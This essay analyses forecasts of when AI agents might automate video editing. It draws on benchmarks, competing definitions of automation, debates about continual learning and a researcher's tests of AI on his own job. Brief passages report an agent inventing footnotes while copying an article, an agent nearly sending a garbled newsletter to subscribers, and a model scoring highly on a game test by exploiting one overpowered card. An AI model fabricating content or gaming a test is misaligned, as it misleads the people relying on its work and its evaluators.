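The way developers train models gives a reason to expect slower progress in video editing than in software. They rely partly on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can check each attempt, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the technique is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. For example, a program can check that a commercial lasts sixty seconds, but not that it makes viewers trust the company.

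In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. If they are right, a forecaster who applies the trend in software tasks to video editing will predict dates that are too early, by a growing margin.

METR's own results support part of this. Newsroom America reports that in the November tests, METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original tasks were all scored automatically and never required working with anyone else. Agents showed the same weakness in video editing on Timeline-Bench,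 where most of their failed edits failed only the quality test.

These findings show that AI is worse at open-ended work today, but not that it is improving more slowly. To compare rates of improvement, researchers need scores from at least two dates, which the Remote Labor Index provides. People decide whether its projects succeed, often by looking or listening, and the best score rose sixfold in under a year. The few successes in the first tests included work that a program could not check. Mazeika and colleagues found that most were creative, such as sound effects for a retro video game, logos and advertising images.

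The score rose sixfold, but from only 2.5%, and an unknown part of the rise came from changes to the test. The Center for AI Safety announced a single overall figure, so the gains may have come disproportionately from projects that depend on code.

Records from ordinary work also show agents improving, though somewhat more slowly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks that its researchers give them. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In log-odds, these are gains of about 0.15 and 0.18 a month, compared with 0.25 on the Remote Labor Index. The comparison is rough because the researchers may have changed what they asked agents to do over those months.

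Whether a program can check the work only partly explains which tasks are hard for AI. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, even though code is relatively easy to test. The repair tasks in AgenticVBench have definite faults to find, but agents did badly on them because they misperceived the video. Misperception could disappear quickly, whereas judging what viewers will like is much harder to train with automatic checks. Both problems hold agents back in editing, so it is hard to justify applying METR's 3.6 months to editing or assuming that editing will take decades.

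### Scores near zero and near the top

An agent can improve a lot while its score stays near zero. If its log-odds rise by 0.249 a month, it takes about nine months to go from 0.1% to 1%, ten more to reach 10%, and another nine to reach 50%. On a test of 240 projects, going from 0.1% to 1% means going from no completed projects to about two. Someone watching the score over those first nine months might conclude that AI was decades away from doing the work, even though the agent's log-odds were rising as fast as they would later.

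The Elo scores that Mazeika and colleagues report can reveal such hidden progress, but we can't use them to predict when clients will start accepting an agent's work, because the scores don't show how many more points the agent needs to reach that level.

As models approach the top of a test, too few hard tasks remain to separate good models from better ones. When METR tested Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% range as 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the ends of that range are about 13 months apart. Small decisions in the analysis also affect the results more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably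 measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it then had, and it has since added longer ones.

Cotra's own forecasts show how easily a noisy result can mislead. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her original prediction, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

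### What another round of tests could settle

Mid-range scores are the most useful for choosing between curves, and scores on the Remote Labor Index are just entering that range. By December 2026, five months after the July tests, the straight line reaches 24% and the logistic curve reaches 39%. With 240 projects, the margin of error on either score would be about six points, so a single new result could be strong evidence against one of the curves if the test conditions stayed the same.

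If the setup stays the same, a harness designed for July's models may hold back a later one, and clients will use whatever works best. The researchers could therefore test each new model twice, once in the July setup and once in the best setup available. They could also use the July setup to rerun the October 2025 agents that still exist. The July-setup scores would show how fast the models were improving, and the difference between each new model's two scores would show how much the tools added.

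This would be fairly cheap. At Fable 5's spending limit of $150 a project, one full run costs at most $36,000. Grading takes about 137 hours if three graders each spend 11.4 minutes on every project, the average in 2025.

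## Deciding when a job counts as automated

A curve fitted to benchmark scores can estimate the month in which agents will reach 50% or 95%, but neither score establishes that AI can do a video editor's job. Forecasting when it can requires specifying which editor, how much of the work the AI must do, and how good, cheap and independent it must be. In *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), a post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

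### What a definition has to settle

The official occupation of film and video editor covers people who do very different work. A wedding editor turns one day's footage into a film for a couple who will probably never commission another. A news editor may have twenty minutes to cut a report that must be accurate and legally safe to broadcast. A feature film editor spends months with a director, choosing among many takes of each scene. Agents might make good wedding films years before any director would trust them with a feature. The finished videos in Timeline-Bench last about five minutes at most, so its results are very weak evidence about whether agents can edit feature films.

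The share of the work that AI must be able to do also matters, especially near 100%. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast gave even odds that within 25 years AI could automate 90% of the tasks that people then did for pay. For 99% of tasks, the median forecast was 50 years, so raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the expected time.

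Those last points matter because any remaining human work limits how much a firm can produce. If people still have to do a share *s* of the original hours on each commercial, a firm with the same staff can make at most 1/*s* times as many commercials. The limit is ten times as many if editors do 10% of the old work and a hundred times as many if they do 1%, but editing hours set no limit if they do none. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, considers this the weakest point in his own argument that AI could transform science, because AI that automated only 99% of research might have much smaller effects than AI that automated all of it.

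Definitions also differ in how skilled a human the AI is compared with. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most professions "at least as well as a typical human". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a much stricter definition, in which the AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, someone better than nine in ten of their colleagues.

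Other forecasts use a lower bar. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of AI's attempts at text-based tasks. They project that, if recent trends continue, leading models will complete most such tasks at "minimally sufficient quality" 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. A commercial of that quality could still lose to a professional's in nearly every blind comparison, so someone could expect AI to pass this bar in editing by 2030 and still expect editors to keep winning those comparisons for years.

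Definitions of automation differ as widely on cost. The Forecasting Research Institute allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as the same human labour. At the median American editor's pay, that would be about $355,000 a year, which few employers would pay for similar work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) requires machines to be cheaper than people.

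A definition of an automated job also has to include how much help the AI may get. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026), a researcher tries AI on tasks from their own work and counts a task as completed only if they would want to use the result. The AI works alone on every task except one, for which it gets two rounds of comments. Allowing comments seems fair for video editing too, since human editors also get them from clients. The researcher warns that AI completing these tasks by early 2029 would not mean losing the job by then, so the milestone measures what AI can do, not whether it is used.

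The published definitions combine these choices in different ways.

| Definition | Work covered | Standard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Most human professions | At least as good as a typical human | Not stated |
| Grace and colleagues | Every task, or every occupation | Better than human workers | Lower than human workers' |
| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Up to five times the human cost |

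None of the three definitions is stricter than the others in every case. An AI that did everything slightly better than the average worker at half the price would meet the definition of Grace and colleagues but could fail the Forecasting Research Institute's. An AI that outperformed the best professionals but cost three times as much would fail the first definition and could meet the second.

### The last person to leave

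Some forecasts are about "full automation", but that may not be a useful way to avoid these choices. If it means that no person takes any part in making videos, the date is when the last person stops working on them, which may have little to do with what AI can do.

A hypothetical firm uses agents to make 12,000 short commercials a year, which it sells for $200 each. The same output would once have taken about 120 editors, at two or three days per commercial. The firm now employs one editor, for $71,000 a year, to improve the agents' standing instructions and discard the occasional dull opening. The firm's revenue is $2.4 million, so her work covers her salary if it raises revenue by 3%. If the firm grows tenfold and her instructions apply to every video, a 0.3% increase is enough.

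The editing at this firm would not be fully automated, though most people would say that AI had taken it over. It might never be, because cheap agents let the firm make more videos, which makes it easier to justify keeping her. She might also stay for reasons unrelated to her skill, such as a broadcaster's contract that requires a named person to approve each film. Similarly, driverless cars would not be fully automated in the literal sense if one employee could step in remotely for every car in a country.

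One objection is that a person who only writes the request should not count as doing part of the job. When a company hires a human editor, someone there writes a brief, but that doesn't mean the editor can't do the job. An advanced AI might need only one sentence from the client, and could ask about anything unclear.

The objection holds for clients but not for the editor in the example, because throwing out dull openings is part of editing. It also requires a limit on what a request may contain. A client might ask, "Make us a sixty-second commercial from these interviews," but someone who writes, "Open on the second customer, cut away before she looks down, and hold the last shot for two seconds," is editing, even if they never touch the footage.

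A definition can avoid most of this problem by limiting human involvement instead of forbidding it. It could let people give only the instructions that a client with no editing training could give, or cap their time at 5% of what a professional would need. The exact cap would be arbitrary, but a firm could then keep an inexpensive, slightly useful worker without delaying the date when the job counts as automated.

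### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra avoids the problem of the last person in another way, by asking how much output would fall if all the people disappeared. Farm output would fall by 100%, because tractors and harvesters do nothing without people. It would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers lost their machines. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

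She defines three milestones for any sector:

- *Adequacy* is the first time that machines alone can produce anything at all.
- *Parity* is the first time that removing the AIs would hurt output more than removing the people. This is a different sense of the word from parity in blind comparisons, where two sides win equally often.
- *Supremacy* is the first time that removing the people would increase output. Chess has reached this point, because computers win more games per dollar without human partners.

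The table applies them to an invented video-editing company. Output is the number of commercials that clients accept each month, scaled so that the company's normal output is 100 in every row.

| People and AI together | People alone | AI alone | What the company has reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 0 | No milestone |
| 100 | 60 | 15 | Adequacy |
| 100 | 40 | 55 | Parity |
| 100 | 30 | 80 | Parity, with a loss of less than 25% from removing people |
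| 100 | 20 | 110 | Supremacy |

A company can still need its editors at parity. In the third row, it would lose 45% of its commercials by dismissing them. The editors might still be much better than the agents at choosing shots, for example, while the agents did most of the searching and assembly.

By autumn 2026, agents had probably reached adequacy in editing short videos. The best one on Timeline-Bench passed every test on about a quarter of its assignments, so a company that dismissed only its editors could still deliver some good commercials. If it dismissed everyone else too, nobody would be left to film the interviews or agree on the brief with the client, and it might soon deliver nothing. Cotra points out that people may not notice when a sector first reaches adequacy, because nobody hands work over to machines that can barely do it.

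Her own definition of full automation, written for AI research, falls between parity and supremacy. Research counts as fully automated if the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. In January 2026, she predicted a 10% chance that this standard would be met by the end of the year. She calls the threshold "pretty arbitrary". To meet it at the editing company, the agents alone would have to produce more than 75 commercials for every 100 that they and the editors produce together.

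This test works better than waiting for the last person to leave, because the editor who adds 3% no longer keeps the job from counting as automated. However, a company could pass the test without reaching parity. If agents and editors make 100 commercials together, and the agents could make 80 alone and the editors 90, dismissing the editors would reduce output by only 20%, but that is still more than the 10% lost by switching off the AI. This can happen whenever the agents and the editors could each do most of the work alone.

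The result also depends on how the company measures output, and over what period. Suppose that without its editors it makes 80 commercials instead of 100, and they are plainer and sell for 15% less. Output has fallen by 20% in commercials but by 32% in revenue, so the company passes only if it counts commercials. A company with a good reputation and a lot of half-finished work might also do well for a month after dismissing its editors, then lose its clients over the following year.

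It is also unclear who counts as technical staff. Cotra imagined that, at her threshold, human researchers would still set broad goals for teams of thousands of agents. The equivalent at an editing company would be a creative director who decides what each campaign is about. If the milestone requires the company to dismiss the creative director as well as the editors, it could come much later.

Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy at AI research within a couple of years, if it hasn't already, then parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. The last step is short because AI that does research speeds up the development of better AI. Video-editing agents don't speed up their own development this way, so there is no reason to expect the same spacing in a video company.

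### How wording moved the dates in a survey

The best evidence that definitions affect forecasts comes from a survey by Grace and colleagues. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues answered questions about the future of the field. To keep the survey short, the team gave each respondent a random selection of the questions.

One version, about tasks, defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, about occupations, counted an occupation as fully automatable once unaided machines could do it "better and more cheaply than human workers", and defined "full automation of labor" as the point "when all occupations are fully automatable". Both versions included instructions for respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself,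 such as serving on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates below are the years in which the average curve reached 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
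| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If occupations are made of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, so the forecast dates for tasks and occupations should be about the same. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a gap in the raw answers from 2023 too, so averaging didn't create it. Among respondents asked for the number of years until a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations.

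Even with the same definition, the form of the question made a large difference. Half the respondents gave a year for each probability, and the other half gave a probability for each year. On the task version, the first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance in 17 years and the second group's in 34.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap between the task and occupation dates, but they offer several possibilities. Only the task version asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the occupation dates may include the chance of a war or another disaster. That could explain some delay, but respondents would have to expect very severe disruption to produce a 69-year gap.

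The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. For the last occupation, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. The group that includes film and video editors, artists, athletes and journalists came fifth, with 39.

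In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues also suggest two ways respondents may have misread the questions. They may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told not to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, makes the second mistake when it describes the occupation estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

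Respondents may also have thought that a job involves something that a list of tasks leaves out. If so, the occupation date should be later, and the gap is not a mistake. A future survey could test most of these explanations cheaply by giving some respondents the occupation question without the list of jobs, or with the sentence about disruption added.

Adamczewski treats the two versions as the same question and combines the answers, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He worries that people will otherwise pick whichever date suits them. Of seven articles he found that cited either result, six gave only the task date. Combining the answers prevents this, but if some respondents were forecasting capability and others adoption, the combined figure isn't a valid forecast of either one.

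The predicted dates are now badly outdated. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. By the summer of 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) was describing AI proving dozens of theorems within weeks. The gap between the two wordings is the more useful finding, since it appeared in all three surveys.

A fourth survey took place in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed its results as "coming soon". The newer panel at the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of 2050, assuming that the milestone arrives before 2100. The panel's definition excludes physical work, and the milestone counts as reached only when most of the panel agrees, so we can't use the date to tell whether experts have become more or less optimistic since 2023.

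### A milestone for video editing

Even a careful forecaster can leave a milestone too vague to settle. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI could probably make a coherent four-minute video with at least two characters from a one-paragraph request. She thought it probably could not make a film of more than ten minutes that she would struggle to distinguish from short films at festivals. She specified the request, the length and a budget similar to a human's pay, but the second prediction depends on her own judgment, and she says she is not a film buff. When she reviewed that year's predictions, she found that one about mathematics papers, which she had thought was clearly settled, was more ambiguous.

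For editing, the client is a better judge. A checkable milestone could be that *an agent on public sale can edit short videos on commission as acceptably and cheaply as a freelance editor can*, with the following conditions.

| Choice | Condition |
|---|---|
| Work | Videos of up to three minutes, cut from footage that the client supplies, including the editable project file if the client wants one |
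| Sample | 400 commissions, chosen at random over six months from those that clients post on a large freelance marketplace |
| Comparison | A freelancer chosen at random from those who offer to do the job within the client's budget, using any tools they like |
| Human help | The client's original message, answers to questions, and up to two rounds of comments; nobody else works on the agent's version |
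| Judge | The client, who sees both versions unlabelled and decides separately whether each is worth paying for |
| Quality | The agent's acceptance rate is at most 10 points below the freelancers', even at the low end of the 95% range |
| Cost | The agent's total bill, including failed attempts, is no higher than the freelancers' fees |
| Date | The last day of the first test that an agent passes |

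A sample of 400 projects is large enough for this. If clients accepted 85% of the work from each side, the margin of error on the difference would be about five points, so an agent as good as the freelancers would nearly always pass. The fees would be about $253,000 at the Remote Labor Index's mean price of $633 per project. To keep the versions anonymous, the marketplace would have to relay all messages in writing.

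Letting freelancers use AI makes the test harder. Many of them will use it, so the agent alone has to do nearly as well as a person and AI together, which is close to Cotra's 25% threshold. If the freelancers had to work without AI, the test would be closer to her definition of parity, and an agent would probably pass it sooner. The agents on Timeline-Bench would probably have failed either version in autumn 2026, unless clients accept far more of their weaker edits than seems likely.

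The 10-point margin is still a judgment call, and clients who agree to take part may be more open to AI than others. A pass would be no evidence about news or feature films, and only weak evidence about staff editors, whose work doesn't arrive as separate commissions. It also wouldn't show that freelancers were losing work, since a client who accepted both versions in the test might still hire the freelancer next time. A date for when AI replaces freelancers would need a separate milestone, such as the first year in which clients gave AI more than half of these commissions.

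## What a set of tasks leaves out of a job

An agent that matched freelance editors on 400 separate commissions might still do badly as a staff editor. A freelancer can often forget a client once the client accepts the video, but a staff editor has to make another one for the same people the next week, and they expect her to remember what they disliked about the last. Besides finishing each video, she has to learn what her employers like, work out what they want, notice problems that nobody mentioned, keep small errors from accumulating, and take responsibility for the result.

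### A hundred hours of podcast production

The best-known argument that AI can't yet do this comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast and employs editors. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) estimates that he has spent more than a hundred hours building small AI tools for the work that follows a recording. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that could do nearly all knowledge work.) He had language models rewrite automatic transcripts for readability, pick out clips to post, and help him write essays passage by passage. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks, even though the tasks are short and begin and end in text, which should suit a language model.

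Patel complained mainly that the models didn't get better. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what excited him and what held the audience's attention. A model could learn a little within a session. When he rewrote its bad paragraphs and showed it his versions, its suggestions became useful after about four paragraphs, but by the next session it had lost what it had learned. Claude 4 Opus could technically rewrite his transcripts, but he still paid a person to do it because the person would improve.

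Researchers call the missing ability *continual learning*, which means improving through experience and keeping the improvement. Patel argues that written instructions can't replace it. He imagines a saxophone student who tries once, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher then gives notes about the mistake to the next beginner. No beginner would play well on the first try, however good the notes became.

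Patel offered an even bet that by 2032 someone could hire an AI video editor that, after six months, would understand his preferences, channel and audience as well as a person would. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) still expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. He also argued that training models in advance can't replace such learning, because a worker makes perhaps a hundred judgements a day that depend on the particular company and change from one day to the next.

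### Can notes replace experience?

Two critics thought Patel was mostly describing his own inexperience with the tools. In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler (2025) replies that serious users spend a hundred hours with them every week or two, and that ordinary memory features already carry preferences from one session to the next. He concedes that AI can't yet fully replace a high-end video editor.

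The other critic, Zvi Mowshowitz, argues in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that if four corrected paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save a collection of corrected paragraphs and start every session with it. Mowshowitz also thinks the comparison with employees is unfair, because many employees cost more than they produce for years while senior colleagues train them. Hardly anyone invests that much in an AI tool, partly because a better model will soon replace it. He was inclined to bet that the AI video editor would arrive by Patel's date.

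Results from later models support the critics on text. Every, a media company, built a copyediting agent from more than 30,000 past edits by its editor in chief, Kate Lee. Its chief executive had wanted one for years, but models weren't good enough until GPT-5.6. Lee still reviews each article, and another agent updates the copyediting agent's instructions based on which suggestions she accepted. In *AI #176 Part 1*, Mowshowitz himself reports that he came to trust Claude Fable to check facts and copyedit his work, while earlier models had not seemed worth the effort.

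A reporter at the technology newsletter Platformer had more mixed results when she tried to copy her boss, Casey Newton, with AI. For *How much of my boss's job can AI do?*, she gave Claude Fable 5 nearly six years of published posts, all Newton's edits to her articles, and almost a year of team chat. Newton accepted the agent's first story pitch. The agent broke down partway through its first column for him, but with help it wrote a pretty good one. It was much weaker as an editor. About 70% of its comments missed the point, compared with about 5% of Newton's. But it worked so fast that she found the useful comments worth having.

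These agents keep preferences because someone collected a large archive and maintains the instructions. Video editors have less to collect because many of their decisions never appear in writing. On Timeline-Bench, general editing advice hardly changed human editors' ratings of the agent's films, which fits Patel's view that notes alone don't teach a skill. But this result doesn't settle the dispute, because the agent received general advice rather than a record of one employer's preferences.

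A model could also keep the experience itself instead of notes about it. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) considers whether six months of work might fit into a model's *context*, the material it can consider at once, but doubts that this is practical. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an older open model, needs 320 kilobytes of memory for each token, the small unit in which models process material. An hour of video takes about a million tokens, so the four hours of interviews for one commercial would fill 1.28 terabytes. Newer designs can store context much more compactly. An agent could also discard footage after describing it, but it would then be relying on notes again.

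Results from tests of learning vary with the model and the kind of experience. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, Ou and Burnham (2026) had agents play the opening of an obscure card-based game up to 30 times, taking notes. They chose a game that agents could play entirely in text, so that poor vision wouldn't be the main cause of failure. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve, and scored far below an experienced player's 20 out of 21. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 points, though a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

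Three months later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the researchers then banned. The same model did very well on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar game environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that it needed fewer actions than the human baseline, so it can learn quickly within a session.

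Keeping that learning for later work is harder. *AhaBench* (2026) gives agents the same test after different amounts of earlier experience, so any difference can be attributed to learning. Solving earlier mysteries helped some models solve new ones, most clearly Qwen 3.6 Plus, which gained 12.57 points. *AhaBench* nevertheless concluded in September that frontier agents were not yet continual learners.

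In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel still thought in August 2026 that AI couldn't do whole jobs as well as people if it had to rely on notes between sessions. This counts against a prediction by the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, reported in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Even if Patel is right about that, the lack of continual learning may not be the first obstacle in every job. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought that some extra training would probably make AI good at Patel's podcast tasks, and that something other than continual learning holds AI back on most useful tasks. Video editing seems to be an example, since an agent that sees only stills and can't hear the music will struggle to learn an employer's taste in rhythm, however good its memory is.

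### Asking and noticing

A staff editor who hears "we need something for the website" may know that her director usually means a short customer story, and ask only which customer. Benchmark builders mostly filter out work that depends on such conversations. *AhaBench* tests part of this skill in one exercise, where the agent questions a partner who knows the solution to a mystery. Every model scored far lower this way than it did with hints. This suggests that the models could often use the right information when they had it, but didn't ask the questions needed to get it.

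Workers sometimes notice problems that nobody knew to ask about. An editor cutting the commercial might recognise a customer who has since sued the company. A test designer can hide a problem like this in the files, but only one the designer has thought of, so it is hard to measure how often agents miss unexpected problems compared with employees. Employees miss many too. For example, Mowshowitz once paid a prestigious accounting firm that left his city tax off his return, and he noticed the omission himself.

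### How errors add up

An agent that is reliable on each step can be unreliable over a long project. If it gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Checking can change this a great deal. Let *e* be the error rate per step, *c* the share of errors that someone or something catches and fixes, and *n* the number of steps:

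chance that everything is right = (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

With a 5% error rate, the results are:

| Errors caught and fixed | Ten steps | A hundred steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.6% |
| Half | 78% | 8% |
| 80% | 90% | 37% |
| 95% | 98% | 78% |

Errors often come in clusters. An agent that misreads the brief may get most of the steps wrong on that project and none wrong on the next. A 5% error rate on each of ten steps could leave anywhere from 50% to 95% of projects free of errors, depending on how the errors are spread across projects. Clustering therefore usually leaves more projects free of errors than the formula predicts, but it can make checking less effective, because an agent that misread the brief will check its work against the same misreading.

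*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) shows how much scores can fall when assignments build on each other. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments in one professional role, and later assignments depend on earlier files, methods and user preferences. In one series, an agent works out which bug fixes affect a company's computer chips, tests and adapts the fixes, and finally writes a notice of faults for customers. It must satisfy every item on an assignment's checklist, which has about 27 items on average, before it can start the next.

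The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks, with one chance to revise each assignment after feedback. An agent that passed 75% of the assignments it reached would get almost the same results, completing 24% of the tasks (0.75⁵) and passing 46% of all assignments, since those it never reached count as failures. The low scores are therefore compatible with fairly good performance on each assignment the system reached, though an employer who needed all five would usually not get them.

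Checking catches some kinds of errors better than others. Patel also gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices. Mowshowitz expected it by then because a tax return breaks down into small steps that the agent or another AI can verify. An editing agent can similarly check the length of a commercial and the spelling of the captions, but Timeline-Bench showed that it is much worse at catching a dull opening. In the formula, *c* may be close to 1 for captions and close to 0 for pacing.

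Someone also has to answer for the errors that get through. An agent has no income or reputation to lose, so that responsibility falls on whoever uses or sells it. A company that sold AI-made commercials could take on that responsibility without human editors by offering refunds and insuring itself against claims, much as employers cover their employees' mistakes. The cost would depend on how often serious errors occurred. The company would probably still pay someone to review commercials that could do serious damage.

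People also do things for a colleague that they wouldn't do for software. The Platformer reporter had Claude remind her about unfinished work, as Newton does, but she didn't care what Claude thought of her, so the reminders didn't make her more productive.

### A researcher tests AI on his own job

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI to do three tasks that he or his colleagues had already done. He chose tasks that mattered to his work and that he expected to be fairly hard for AI, and he spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. To succeed, the AI had to produce something he would want to use.

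| Task | Result | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for an economic model with over 40 parameters | Claude Code made a working site, but many of its predictions were badly wrong and some features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied survey data | Claude Opus 4.5's article still had so many small errors after about 40 comments that Ho would rather have started again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
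| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and Substack, a newsletter service | ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The third task takes Ho about two hours of tedious copying and formatting, and he had expected some of it to be easy for AI. At one point the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. The article wasn't sent, and Ho was there to intervene, but sending it would count the same in a success rate as any other failure. An employer might have someone watch every run to prevent such a mistake, but that would use up much of the time saved.

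Epoch AI's list of Ho's publications shows no repeat of the test as of October 2026. The closest is *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Denain, Kwon and Ho, 2026), which proposes a new way to track the automation of AI research. Later models still provide some evidence about his dates.

His forecast for the website now looks too cautious. He expected AI to manage software tasks of about a day by December, and guessed that the website would take a person several days. In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured time horizons of up to 27 hours, which is more than three eight-hour working days. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best model scored 56% on MirrorCode, a test in which AI rebuilds real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. Neither result shows that AI would get the details of this economic model right.

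The article is harder to judge. In mid-2026 the newsletter Confluence published an edition, *The View from Halfway Through 2026*, that Claude Fable had researched, written and edited in 30 minutes, and the human editors changed nothing. This is weak evidence that Ho would want to use an AI's article, because the editors had run a similar experiment at the end of 2025 with Opus 4.5, the model that failed Ho's test. The agent at Platformer made about one factual error every two columns, which the reporter thought was not much worse than a human writer.

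OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the best yet at using computers and browsers, but the model did very badly on Timeline-Bench when it had to operate an editing program through the screen. The publishing task, copying an article into Substack, is much simpler, so Ho's date of mid-2028 may well be too late. Someone would have to rerun the task to find out.

### Where the worker's time goes next

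Ho's latest date for any one of the three tasks is early 2029. He gave AI only even odds of being able to write the article by then, and it might fail at one of the other tasks, so the date for all three together should probably be later.

Even then he would probably still have work, because his job would change as AI took over parts of it. Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcast interviews mainly by writing questions in advance. If AI did that better, they would focus on understanding its questions and asking good follow-ups during the recording. The *bottleneck*, the part of the work that limits the result, would have moved. Ho thinks bottlenecks can keep moving for a surprisingly long time, partly because people often don't discover the next one until they reach it. Forecasters who reduce a job to one activity will therefore tend to set too early a date for AI to replace the worker.

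An agent that found the best interview lines for the sixty-second commercial would leave the editor more time to choose shots and talk to the client. If agents learned to choose shots well, the client's indecision might become the main cause of delay. Patel describes the same pattern in AI as a whole. He says that if he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work.

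The parts of a job that AI can't yet do offer workers only limited reassurance. They may take so little time that one editor could cover the work of ten. They may also pay less. If all that remained was checking that captions spelled customers' names correctly, a company could hire someone without editing skills. And AI may soon do those parts too, perhaps before the editor has had time to get good at them. Ho expects AI to overcome the last bottlenecks in his job within a handful of years after 2029.

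Mowshowitz adds that most white-collar hours don't go to distinctive work like Patel's. If he is right, many jobs have fewer tasks that could become the next bottleneck as AI takes over others. A wedding editor who applies the same style every week may run out of such tasks sooner than an editor who helps a director find the story in a documentary. Clients who can afford more films may also want more ambitious ones, which could create new work, but people won't necessarily be better than AI at that work.

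### What workers gain by running their own tests

Ho would like economists, lawyers and other professionals to repeat his test on three of their own regular tasks. This has clear advantages over a standard benchmark. The worker knows what the task is for, can supply the messy files that go with it, and can say whether they would use the result. It is also cheap, since Ho's own test took a few hours, whereas he estimates that the professionals' time on GDPval's tasks alone cost about $700,000.

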